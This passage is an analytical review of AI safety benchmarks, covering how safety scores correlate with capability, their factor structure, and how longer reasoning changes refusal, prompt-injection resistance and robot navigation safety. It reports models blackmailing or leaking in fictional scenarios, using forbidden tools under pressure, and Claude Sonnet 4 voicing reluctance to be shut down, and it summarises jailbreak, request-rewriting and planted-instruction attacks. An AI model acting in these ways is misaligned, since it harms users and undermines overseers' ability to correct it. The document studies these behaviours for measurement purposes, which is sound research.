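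### Safety scores that follow capability

Many safety benchmarks largely measure ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Safetywashing* using a capabilities score for 26 chat models. They took the models' results on twelve ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, MATH and GSM8K, put them on the same scale, and calculated the first principal component, which captured 71 per cent of the variance. A model's capabilities score is its position on this component. For example, the score was −7.6 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 4.9 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

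Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, reversing some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant safer behaviour. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | judging everyday moral questions correctly | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
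| GPQA | answering graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with three kinds of jailbreak | refusing harmful requests | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, three subjects | lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.81 to −0.88 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

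About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capability. A typical capability benchmark would correlate with the first component at about 0.84 (the square root of 0.71), so TruthfulQA is hardly distinguishable from one. Ren and colleagues call presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety "safetywashing".

The figure of one half depends on which tests count as safety benchmarks. GPQA is on the list because researchers had used it to study how people could supervise models that know more than they do, but most testers treat it as a science exam. The models also ranged from very weak to fairly strong, which raises correlations. With 26 models, chance could produce a correlation of up to about 0.39 in either direction, so two of the three jailbreak results are consistent with no relation to capability.

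### Three factors in eight benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published in August 2026, examines how safety scores relate to one another. The researchers asked 192 models the questions from eight benchmarks, collecting one answer per question from each model. For each benchmark, they used the two-parameter IRT model to estimate how strongly each AI model tends to give the answer the benchmark rewards. They then factor-analyzed the estimates for the 134 models with a valid score on every question.

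One factor explained 47 per cent of the variance, two explained 69 per cent and three explained 77 per cent. An index of fit that should reach 0.95 was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. One version of parallel analysis supported three factors and another supported two. The researchers also fitted statistical models to the individual answers and tested how well they predicted the answers of language models left out of the fitting. Adding a second dimension improved the prediction by 14,718 units of log-likelihood, a third by 6,794 and a fourth by 2,286. The researchers use the three-factor solution but consider only the existence of at least two factors firmly established.

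| Factor | Benchmarks | Method of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard (in reverse) | a language model judges the answer |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | a similarity measure; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | a program looks for set phrases |

Refusal strictness is how readily a model refuses. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench consist of harmful requests, and models' results on the two correlated at 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard consists of harmless requests that look harmful, and a model earns a point by answering. Its correlations with the other two benchmarks were between −0.67 and −0.77.

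The negative sign makes sense if each model refuses whenever a request looks more dangerous than some threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, so its HarmBench score rises and its OR-Bench-Hard score falls. A model that could tell the two kinds of request apart perfectly would do well on both benchmarks. The strong negative correlations suggest that models differ more in their thresholds than in how well they recognise harm.

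Averaging safety scores can hide what they measure. The mean correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is −0.18, but it becomes 0.78 if the OR-Bench-Hard scores are reversed. Without that reversal, the three scores partly cancel out when averaged.

Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). If a general safety factor produced that correlation, it would equal the product of their loadings on the factor, so one of the loadings would have to be close to zero. Therefore, no single factor lies behind all eight benchmarks. Contextual harm and refusal strictness correlated at 0.65 and could well share a broader factor.

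The names of the second and third factors are less certain. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both consist of harmful requests that a model should refuse, yet Do-Not-Answer falls under truthfulness and AdvBench under contextual harm. The table shows that the three groups of benchmarks match the three broad ways of scoring the answers, so the factors may differ partly because of the scoring and not the models' behaviour. Truthfulness and contextual harm have only two benchmarks each, which is too few to settle this, but scoring all eight benchmarks with the same judge would help.

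The study also limited every response to 1,024 tokens. This is enough for a refusal or a short reply, but a reasoning model such as o4-mini may use all of them on reasoning before it answers. The three factors therefore describe how models respond when they have few tokens for reasoning.

Another experiment in the same study shows how easily refusal strictness can change. The researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When models applied this to every request, their estimated tendency to refuse on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 logits, compared with 0.92 logits for the largest gain in ability from low to high thinking in GIM. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but a short instruction could hardly improve a model's mathematics by a similar amount. This supports reading θ on a refusal test as a disposition.

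### One dimension or several

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about the number of factors, finding that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through one shared mechanism. The study tested safety in ten languages by giving 61 model configurations the 3,150 prompts of MultiJail, which covers 18 categories of harm, and collecting ten answers to each prompt. It then compared the first two eigenvalues, which measure how much variance the two strongest dimensions capture. The first was 7.37 times the second, above the study's threshold of three.

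The HarmBench audit by Stewart and colleagues found several dimensions behind safety scores. They divided 398 questions into direct requests, requests placed in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. They compared statistical models by how well they predicted held-out answers from 81 language models. The best one-dimensional statistical model gave the actual outcome a typical probability of 72 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for one with a separate dimension for each kind of request.

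The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. Every MultiJail prompt is designed to elicit a harmful answer, and a refusal always counts as safe. In the eight-benchmark study, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also measured nearly the same thing. Tests that only measure whether models refuse harmful requests are therefore likely to yield one strong factor, and adding a test of truthfulness can reveal a second.

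Copyright is an unusual refusal test, because a model cannot reproduce a text that it has not memorised. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright questions, a second dimension still improved the predictions, but it raised the typical probability only from 75 to 76 per cent. The direct and contextual dimensions correlated at 0.79, and copyright correlated with them at 0.45 and 0.60. A general factor with loadings of 0.77 on direct requests, 1.0 on contextual requests and 0.59 on copyright would reproduce all three correlations to within about 0.02. The audit's result is therefore compatible with a strong general tendency to refuse, although this fit does not prove that such a factor exists.

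The choice of models also affects how many factors appear. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models, most of them at four levels of randomness, so their 61 configurations are far from independent. Sixteen of the configurations were Grok models, which gave unsafe answers to between 5 and 28 per cent of the prompts. No GPT, Claude or DeepSeek configuration exceeded 7 per cent. A single factor separating the least safe Grok models from everything else would look dominant in these data, even if the other models differed from one another in several ways.

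The two studies also set different standards. Zhang and colleagues asked whether the first dimension is much stronger than the second, while Stewart and colleagues asked whether more dimensions improve prediction. Both can be true of the same data. The eight-benchmark study comes closest to failing Zhang and colleagues' test, since its second factor added 22 percentage points to the first factor's 47, making the first roughly twice as strong.

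Noise can also change how many factors appear. On a second set of prompts, XSafety, the eigenvalue ratio was only 3.31, which Zhang and colleagues call borderline. XSafety covers other kinds of harm, but Zhang and colleagues also collected only one answer per prompt. In their simulation with a single true factor, the first component captured 73 per cent of the variance with ten answers per prompt and 24 per cent with one. The lower ratio on XSafety could therefore come from noisier data, more dimensions or both.

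When models score nearly perfectly on two refusal tests, the tests may correlate weakly even if both measure the same tendency, as with saturated capability tests. Of the four refusal tests they considered, Stewart and colleagues could analyse only HarmBench, because models passed 92 to 94 per cent of the questions in the other three. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026), 67 of 77 models scored above 95 per cent on the Anthropic Red Team test. Their IRT model still separated the top models widely, but scores of 95.7 and 99.9 per cent on 1,000 questions differ by only 42 unsafe answers. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted one dimension to each benchmark, so their good fit is not evidence that there is only one dimension.

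### Safety tests for agents

Safety tests for agents, which can do harm through actions as well as answers, agree with one another even less. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran up to 22 models on four such tests. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and classifies each record as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo hide instructions in the material an agent reads and test whether the agent follows them. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

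An apparent trade-off that Wang and colleagues saw in seven models disappeared with 18. The share of harmless R-Judge records that a model correctly called safe correlated with its safety on AgentHarm at −0.64 among the seven models and at 0.02 among the 18. When the researchers drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Parallel analysis of the ranks on R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and two capability tests retained no factors. Eighteen models are too few to rule out a general factor, but model rankings clearly differ between tests. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, last on R-Judge's harmless records and second to last on InjecAgent.

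The researchers also compared capability with three outcomes from outside these tests. Their capability measure was the average of standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, and the number of models is in brackets:

| Outcome | Correlation in first set of models | Correlation in larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | 0.60 (20) | not measured |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21) | −0.16 (40) |
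| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.08 (21) | 0.34 (41) |

Among the first 21 models, the more capable ones completed more tasks but were also more likely to blackmail someone or leak information. A general factor that raised every desirable score could not produce that pattern. But the correlation between capability and safe behavior, −0.44, is barely larger than chance would allow with 21 models, and it was 0.07 among the 19 models added later. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that capability generally makes agents behave worse.

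The strongest link was between two tests of harmful compliance. After adjusting for capability, AgentHarm safety correlated with resistance to jailbreaks at 0.72 (95 per cent interval 0.17 to 0.97). This suggests that models that refuse harmful requests in conversation also tend to refuse them when acting as agents. The models that are safer as agents may not refuse more harmless requests, because AgentHarm safety was unrelated to over-refusal on XSTest (−0.01 among 17 models). But most of these models rarely over-refused on XSTest, so there was little variation to explain.

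Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *PropensityBench*, tried to remove ability from the measurement. They gave an agent two tools that could finish the same task, one safe and one harmful, and told it not to use the harmful one. The safe tool always returned an error. Up to twelve messages then put increasing pressure on the agent, for example by bringing a deadline closer. The score, which is the share of scenarios in which the agent used the harmful tool, ranged from 10.5 per cent for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

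Across twelve models, these scores correlated at only about 0.10 with ratings on LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this correlation, but it is too small for the direction to matter. The 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.50 to 0.64, so a moderate relation is still possible. LMArena is also an imperfect measure of ability, since Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between its ratings and their capabilities score.

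In Sehwag and colleagues' test, models that were worse in one domain were usually worse in the others too. Among eleven of the models, the rankings in biology and cyber security correlate at 0.90. Average levels did differ between domains. Claude Sonnet 4 used the harmful tool in 4 per cent of biology scenarios and 21 per cent of those about an AI copying itself or gaining resources. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that unsafe tendencies are highly specific to each domain, but a single factor with different average levels in each domain would produce this pattern, at least within one test where all the scenarios share the same design.

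### How capability gets into a safety score

How a safety benchmark awards points largely determines whether its scores depend on capability. On ETHICS and the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the model has to pick the correct answer, so a more capable model will usually do better. The eight-benchmark study, however, scored free-form answers by their similarity to reference answers and included no capability tests, so whether its truthfulness factor is a capability factor remains an open question.

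The formula for the score can matter as much as the task. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and a common measure of it, the Brier score, has two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 95 per cent of the time and always gives its confidence as 95 per cent, while another is right 60 per cent of the time and always gives 60 per cent. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.05 and 0.24, where lower is better. Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with a measure based on the first part alone.

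R-Judge has a similar problem. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 correlated with MMLU at 0.76, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly called safe correlated at only 0.16. A model can also get a high F1 without being able to tell safe records from unsafe ones. If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, always answering "unsafe" gives an F1 of 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge π is 0.527, which gives an F1 of 0.69, higher than the scores of five real models.

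Other tests give models points for inability. A model gets a high safety score on WMDP by not knowing the answers, which is why those correlations are so strongly negative. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may help explain why a model as small as Llama-3.1-8B came first. A more capable model with the same tendency to do harm would look less safe on both tests.

Scores depend much less on capability when they record a choice open to almost any model, such as refusing a harmful request, answering a harmless one or leaving a forbidden tool alone. Jailbreak scores correlated negatively with capability in the 2024 study (−0.28 to −0.43) but positively in the agent study (0.08 and 0.34). Sycophancy is harder to classify because its strong correlation with capability (−0.67) comes from one set of older models, and developers may since have changed how they train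 against sycophancy.

For these behaviours, the developer seems to matter more than the model's ability. Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability and found that differences between developers accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and more than half in resisting jailbreaks. These shares are rough because each developer contributed only a few models. But they fit the idea that refusal depends largely on how a developer trains its models, which it can change without making them better at mathematics.

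## How safety scores change when the same model reasons longer

When the same model reasons longer, its safety scores stay about the same on some tests. One might expect this, since refusal depends heavily on training and a larger reasoning budget doesn't change the trained model. On other tests, longer reasoning makes models much better at noticing hidden harm and ignoring instructions that an attacker has planted. It can also make them more dangerous, for example when they steer a robot through a crowd.

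### Recognising hidden harm

A text can add up to a harmful request even if no single sentence states it. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split 100 harmful requests into fragments, so that one might name an action and another its target. They scattered the fragments through up to 64,000 tokens of unrelated books and asked the model to describe the complete procedure.

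When a single fragment stated the whole request, the 15 models avoided fulfilling it at least 95 per cent of the time on average. When the models had to piece the request together, the average fell to 55 per cent with no surrounding text and 42 per cent with 64,000 tokens of it. Fu and colleagues then varied the reasoning effort of GPT-oss-120b:

| Surrounding text | Safe at low effort | Medium | High | Gain from low to high (logits) |
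|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% | 1.5 |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% | 2.5 |

Both gains are larger than any low-to-high gain in GIM, though the scales differ.

Longer reasoning seems to help because the model has to work out what the fragments mean together and then judge the result. The first step is usually easy. When Fu and colleagues split harmless objectives in the same way, the smaller GPT-oss-20b reconstructed 95 to 100 per cent of them. On harmful objectives with 16,000 tokens of surrounding text, its written reasoning at low effort was about 300 characters long, and in 72.7 per cent of cases it carried out the request without recognising the harm. At high effort it wrote about 3,900 characters, and the share of such cases fell to 13.0 per cent.

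Longer reasoning helps less once a model identifies most of the harm. With no surrounding text, raising reasoning effort from medium to high added only one point. In some unsafe answers, the model identifies the harm and adds a warning but still complies. These made up 22 per cent of GPT-oss-20b's unsafe answers at low effort and 43 per cent at high effort. Longer reasoning does not directly fix this failure, because the model has already identified the harm.

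The gain could also come partly from the model becoming stricter, which would make it look safer on any test made up only of harmful requests. Safety training can have this effect. One method raised a small model's average score on the fragmented requests from 34 to 82 per cent, but also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 1.6 to 41.2 per cent. The comparison of effort levels covers only harmful objectives, so it can't separate better recognition of harm from greater strictness.

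Matched harmless objectives would separate them. Let *h* be the change in refusals of harmful objectives and *b* the change in refusals of harmless ones, both in logits. If better recognition moves the two equally far in opposite directions, and greater strictness moves them equally far in the same direction, then

change in recognition = (*h* − *b*)/2

change in strictness = (*h* + *b*)/2

For GPT-oss-120b with no surrounding text, refusals of harmful objectives rose by 1.5 logits (*h* = 1.5). The whole gain would come from strictness if refusals of harmless objectives also rose by 1.5 logits, and from recognition if they fell by that much.

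### Why openly harmful requests respond less

When a request states its purpose openly, a model has little to infer, so longer reasoning may not change its response much. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, gave twelve open models reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens and found that refusals on SORRY-Bench hardly changed. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70 per cent of the requests at every budget.

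*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), had reported something similar six months earlier. In one experiment, a program rewrote harmful requests until the model gave a useful answer. It often succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned, usually after removing the malicious purpose from the request. The answer was then often general information that OpenAI's rules allowed, but the grader still marked it as harmful because it compared the answer with the original request.

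Zaremba and colleagues explain the result by arguing that longer reasoning improves only a model's ability to apply safety rules to new cases. To behave safely, they say, a model also needs to have rules, know them and distinguish instructions from other text. If the rules do not settle whether an answer is acceptable, thinking about them for longer may not settle it either.

### Resisting manipulation

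In the OpenAI study, longer reasoning improved safety most clearly when the models had an explicit rule to follow. In one test, o1-preview and o1-mini had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage, which an attacker had filled with examples meant to make them answer 42. For any fixed number of examples, the attack's success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned longer. The success rate of attacks that hid instructions in a web page also fell to zero in most settings.

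More reasoning did not always make attacks less successful. When the attacker tried to make the model give the correct answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed at very small reasoning budgets, apparently because the model could not reason well enough to follow the attacker's instructions. The attack's success rate rose with a little more reasoning and then fell. A safety score can therefore get worse at first because the model has become more capable.

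Zaremba and colleagues also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its content rules, without telling them which of five reasoning levels they faced. The researchers collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tried those prompts at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts from other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
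| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

If every attempt was equally likely to succeed, the probability of success fell from about 1 in 11 to 1 in 23, a safety gain of about 0.8 logits. The gain on the reused prompts was about 0.9 logits. Each level had only 20 successes, so the small differences among the middle levels could easily be due to chance.

The July 2025 study by Wu and colleagues confirms these results for final answers, although it is often cited against them. They told models not to follow any instruction inside a block of data. As the reasoning budget rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35 to about 75 per cent. It also withheld a secret key contained in its instructions in about 80 per cent of attacks, up from about 60 per cent.

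The picture reverses when the researchers score the written reasoning instead of the answer. R1-Qwen-14B's resistance to planted instructions then fell from about 90 per cent at 100 tokens to below 20 per cent at 16,000. Part of this fall follows from the measure. A model fails if harmful content appears anywhere in its reasoning, and a longer text has more places for it to appear. If each token carries the same small risk *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *L* tokens is

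1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴸ*

If the risk of failure per token were constant, a model that failed 1 per cent of the time at 100 tokens would fail 80 per cent of the time at 16,000. The real risk can't be constant, because the score on harmful requests fell by only 20 to 40 points. But the failure rate is still almost guaranteed to rise as reasoning gets longer.

The harm from a bad intermediate step depends on what the attacker wants. A step meant to change the final answer does no harm if the model corrects it, but visible reasoning that contains a secret or dangerous instructions leaks them to an attacker who wants them. Hiding the reasoning reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. In a public competition, people extracted hidden reasoning from both o1 models at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

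Tools create a similar problem, because a model that can call them while reasoning may act before it finishes thinking. Wu and colleagues told open models that they could call outside services during their reasoning, then planted instructions to make unsafe calls. Phi-4's resistance to these instructions fell from 100 to about 87 per cent as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The models could not actually call tools, so the experiment shows that the risk exists but gives little evidence of how large it is in current agents.

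An attacker may also be able to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt designed to do this, and o1-mini was much more vulnerable to it than o1-preview. A developer who sets a high effort level may therefore not get the protection measured at that level, although unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

### The effect of earlier safety training

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that longer reasoning adds more robustness to models that are already robust. It predicts larger gains when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data. The paper also notes that the benefit OpenAI found fades when attackers can use images or the model's gradients, which show how each change to the input affects the output.

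Some of this "rich get richer" pattern could come from measuring robustness in percentages. The same gain of 1 logit raises a score of 5 per cent to 12.5 per cent, but a score of 50 per cent to 73 per cent.

*Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (Balaji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured skill and safety at the same reasoning lengths, which few studies do. It tested two small models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, that another team had trained to reason for a requested number of tokens. The 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained only on mathematics and science, did poorly on 60 harmful questions asked with jailbreaks. After safety training, both models' safety scores rose as the requested length increased from 512 to 3,600 tokens. Scores on science, law-school admission and competition mathematics questions also rose with length, though mathematics scores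 levelled off at about 2,000 tokens.

Skill and safety scores both rise with reasoning length, but this is weak evidence that they share one gain. With only two sizes of one model, almost any two scores that rise with length will appear related. The safety training also used requested lengths of up to 4,000 tokens, so the models may have learned to use longer reasoning well on exactly this kind of question.

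### Acting in time

Longer reasoning can be dangerous in the physical world because it takes time. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) had eight models steer a robot along 36 routes in a simulated city, where pedestrians and traffic kept moving while the model reasoned. Raising effort from each model's default to its highest setting barely changed task success, which went from 94.1 to 94.8 per cent, but collisions rose from 40.7 to 62.0 per run. The share of runs with no collision, hazard or traffic violation fell from 0.7 per cent to zero.

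Xu and colleagues separated collisions that happened while a model was thinking from those that happened while it was acting. The table shows both kinds for each run, first at default effort and then at highest effort.

| Model | Collisions while thinking | Collisions while acting | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21.8 → 34.8 | 8.0 → 17.0 | 7.7 → 14.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.2 → 29.0 | 7.5 → 2.5 | 10.2 → 13.0 |
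| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.6 → 60.7 | 5.4 → 4.2 | 5.8 → 51.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.0 → 44.7 | 8.9 → 1.8 | 5.2 → 24.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5 → 73.0 | 5.5 → 8.2 | 12.6 → 36.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.5 → 74.9 | 7.6 → 5.6 | 42.8 → 66.4 |
| Inkling | 34.2 → 44.0 | 2.4 → 5.3 | 31.2 → 49.8 |
| Grok 4.6 | 72.6 → 87.9 | 5.8 → 2.2 | 38.2 → 53.1 |
| Average | 34.3 → 56.1 | 6.4 → 5.9 | 19.2 → 38.7 |

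Collisions increased because the robots stood in the way for longer while they were thinking. Multiplying the seconds per decision by the number of decisions gives an average thinking time of about 19 minutes per run at default effort and 36 minutes at the highest, so the collision rate during thinking went from about 1.8 to 1.6 per minute. The extra collisions are a hazard for anyone near such a robot, but they are not evidence that longer reasoning made the models careless.

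It is less clear whether longer reasoning improved the decisions themselves. Collisions that happened while a model was acting fell for five models and rose for three, more than doubling for Astra. Even these collisions depend partly on delay, because the information a model acts on is out of date by the time it finishes thinking. Xu and colleagues also ran the test with the world paused while the models thought, which cut collisions at default effort to 3.3 per run. Repeating the paused test at several effort levels would show whether the choices get safer with longer reasoning.

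The default effort setting was not always the lowest, and low effort could be less safe than the default. Sonnet 5 had 38.2 collisions per run at low effort, 20.9 at its default and 46.6 at its highest setting. A tester who compared only the lowest and highest settings would see a modest increase in collisions and miss that the default had about half as many as either.

### Stated attitudes and inconsistent answers

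Longer reasoning can also change what models say about themselves. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 15 sets of questions about attitudes that might matter in advanced AI, such as seeking power or accepting correction. Most scores were flat or noisy as reasoning increased. The clearest change was on questions about being switched off, where the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted shutdown fell from 60 to 47 per cent. The share rose from 72 to 76 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and stayed between 71 and 72 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

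Without reasoning, Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often described a reluctance to stop and said it was unsure whether that reluctance was real or simulated. Its lower score could mean that longer reasoning strengthened a preference for survival, or that it replaced a stock denial with a more tentative answer. Its replies were multiple-choice answers to hypothetical questions, so they do not show that the model would resist a real shutdown.

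The same questions give only limited evidence about honesty. A few sets test models on facts such as whether they have internet access, and most of those scores also showed no clear change. A test of lying would have to establish what a model believes and then check whether its answers differ.

Longer reasoning can also make a model more easily distracted. Gema and colleagues told models that someone has an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probability puzzles, and asked how many fruits the person has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, but only 85 to 90 per cent of the time with long reasoning. But in tests by Wu and colleagues, QwQ-32B became better at ignoring planted text when it reasoned longer. The two tests used different models and different prompts. Wu and colleagues told models which text to ignore, and Gema and colleagues did not.

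A safety score can also hide how consistent a model is. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's errors into bias, which is a steady tendency towards a particular wrong answer, and variance, which is change from one attempt to the next. They call the share of error due to variance incoherence:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance/error

If a question has one safe and one unsafe answer, and a model gives the unsafe one with probability *p*, its expected squared error is *p*. Bias² is *p*² and variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so incoherence, which is variance as a share of error, is 1 − *p*. If the model's unsafe answers fall from 40 to 10 per cent, its incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Incoherence can therefore rise as behaviour gets safer, so we should not read it as a safety score.

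Hägele and colleagues found that errors were more incoherent on questions where models chose to reason longer, including safety questions. Question difficulty explains only part of this. On science questions and coding tasks, a model's longer attempts at a given question were also more incoherent than its shorter ones, though about as accurate. But when the researchers raised the reasoning budget on the science questions, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A model may reason longer because it is unsure, in which case the length doesn't cause the inconsistency. The results from longer attempts therefore don't show that raising the budget makes safety answers less consistent.

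### What the changes say about the three accounts

The table collects the main results for individual models. A positive change means a safer score.

| Behaviour | Model | Change in budget | Change in score | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not fulfilling a request hidden in 64,000 tokens | GPT-oss-120b | low to high | 12% to 63% | +2.5 |
| Ignoring planted instructions | QwQ-32B | 100 to 16,000 tokens | 35% to 75% | +1.7 |
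| Keeping a secret key | QwQ-32B | 100 to 16,000 tokens | 60% to 80% | +1.0 |
| Refusing openly harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | 100 to 16,000 tokens | about 70% throughout | about 0 |
| Accepting shutdown | o3 | low to high | 72% to 76% | +0.2 |
| Accepting shutdown | Claude Sonnet 4 | none to 16,384 tokens | 60% to 47% | −0.5 |

Longer reasoning does not raise all safety scores together. Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence, because they ran the same twelve models on three tests with the same reasoning budgets. With longer reasoning, the models on average got better at ignoring planted instructions and keeping secrets, but no better at refusing harmful requests.

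This result is still consistent with longer reasoning raising general ability. Refusal has little relation to ability across different models, so if longer reasoning raised only ability, refusal would not change. Scores would rise on safety tests that require solving a problem, such as working out what scattered fragments add up to or which instruction takes priority. Much of the apparent gain in safety may therefore be a gain in capability, which these tests also measure.

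The questions about attitudes are harder to explain this way. With longer reasoning, OpenAI's o3-mini became more willing to accept shutdown, but its score got worse on questions about preferring immediate rewards to later ones. These opposite changes rule out a uniform rise in safety, but a single factor can still produce them if its loadings on the two tests have opposite signs. In that case, Sonnet 4's score on rewards should have improved, because it became much less willing to accept shutdown, but the score changed by less than two points.

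That is weak evidence for separate gains. The loading on rewards may be too small to produce a visible change in Sonnet 4. The o3-mini result could also be chance, since nine models and 15 sets of questions give 135 trends. Gema and colleagues counted a trend only if the 95 per cent intervals did not overlap, but simply comparing two budgets under that rule would still give about one false trend in 135.

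### What a factor study of safety gains would need

Like a study of capability gains, a factor study of safety gains would need to run every model on every test at every reasoning budget, with several tests of each behaviour. The largest gain and the largest loss in the table come from different models, so we can't tell whether models that gain on one behaviour tend to lose on the other. The study would also need ordinary capability tests at each budget, to check whether any correlation between safety gains remains after accounting for capability gains.

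The researchers should score all the tests of a behaviour in the same way. The three factors found among safety scores may partly reflect different scoring methods, and a larger reasoning budget adds to this risk. If one test scored the final answer and another scored the visible reasoning, a larger budget might raise the first score and lower the second even if the behaviour they were meant to measure stayed the same. Final answers, leaks in the reasoning and tool calls should have separate scores. Refusal tests should include matched harmless requests, and tests of physical action should include a version in which the environment pauses while the model reasons.

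Testing a model at only two reasoning budgets is not enough, because its safety score may peak between them, as Sonnet 5's did in the navigation test. Capability scores can also peak below the maximum budget. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 states that the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at high effort rather than maximum. Each question also needs repeated answers. Hägele and colleagues usually collected at least 30 per question, enough to distinguish a model that always gives a borderline answer from one that alternates between safe and unsafe ones.

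An easy first step would be to calculate how much each of the twelve open models that Wu and colleagues tested gains on planted instructions and on secret keys, and see whether the two gains correlate. The answer would be rough, because several of the models are versions of DeepSeek R1, including some that differ mainly in their safety training. But if comparing those versions showed that safety training changed the gains on these two tests without changing the gains in mathematics, that would be direct evidence that safety gains and mathematics gains can change separately.

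## Predicting risk in a domain not tested at full budget

A developer that cannot run every test at a large reasoning budget has to forecast some of the results. For example, it might run its mathematics and coding tests at both a small and a large budget, but its cyber-attack test only at the small one. It can then use the gains in mathematics and coding to estimate how the model would do on the cyber-attack test at the large budget. That estimate can be wrong for any one domain, and the chance of missing a dangerous result grows with the number of domains the developer doesn't test at the large budget.

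### The forecast and its error

The forecast combines a shared gain with a separate part for each domain:

domain gain = loading × general gain + remainder

The general gain is estimated from the tests that the developer ran at both budgets, and the loading from other models tested at both budgets in the missing domain. The remainder can't be known without running the test, so the forecast sets it to zero. The remainder's spread among earlier models shows how wrong the forecast may be.

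Suppose a model solves a cyber-attack task 27 per cent of the time at the small budget, which is −1 logit. With a general gain of 0.8 logits and a loading of 1, the forecast for the large budget is −0.2 logits, or 45 per cent. If the remainders follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, the success rate at the large budget will fall between 31 and 60 per cent in about 95 per cent of cases.

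The spread of 0.3 is an assumption. In GIM, a model's ability in one category usually differed from its overall ability by no more than a few tenths of a logit, but those categories share many skills, and ability probably varies more across separate benchmarks. The spread is also hard to estimate. If the developer calculated 0.3 from ten earlier models, the true value could easily be from 0.21 to 0.55. At 0.55, the forecast range widens to 22 to 71 per cent.

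The estimate of the general gain also has error. If its standard error is 0.2 logits, the range widens only slightly, from 31–60 to 29–62 per cent. But this error shifts the forecasts for all domains in the same direction, so it doesn't average out across them.

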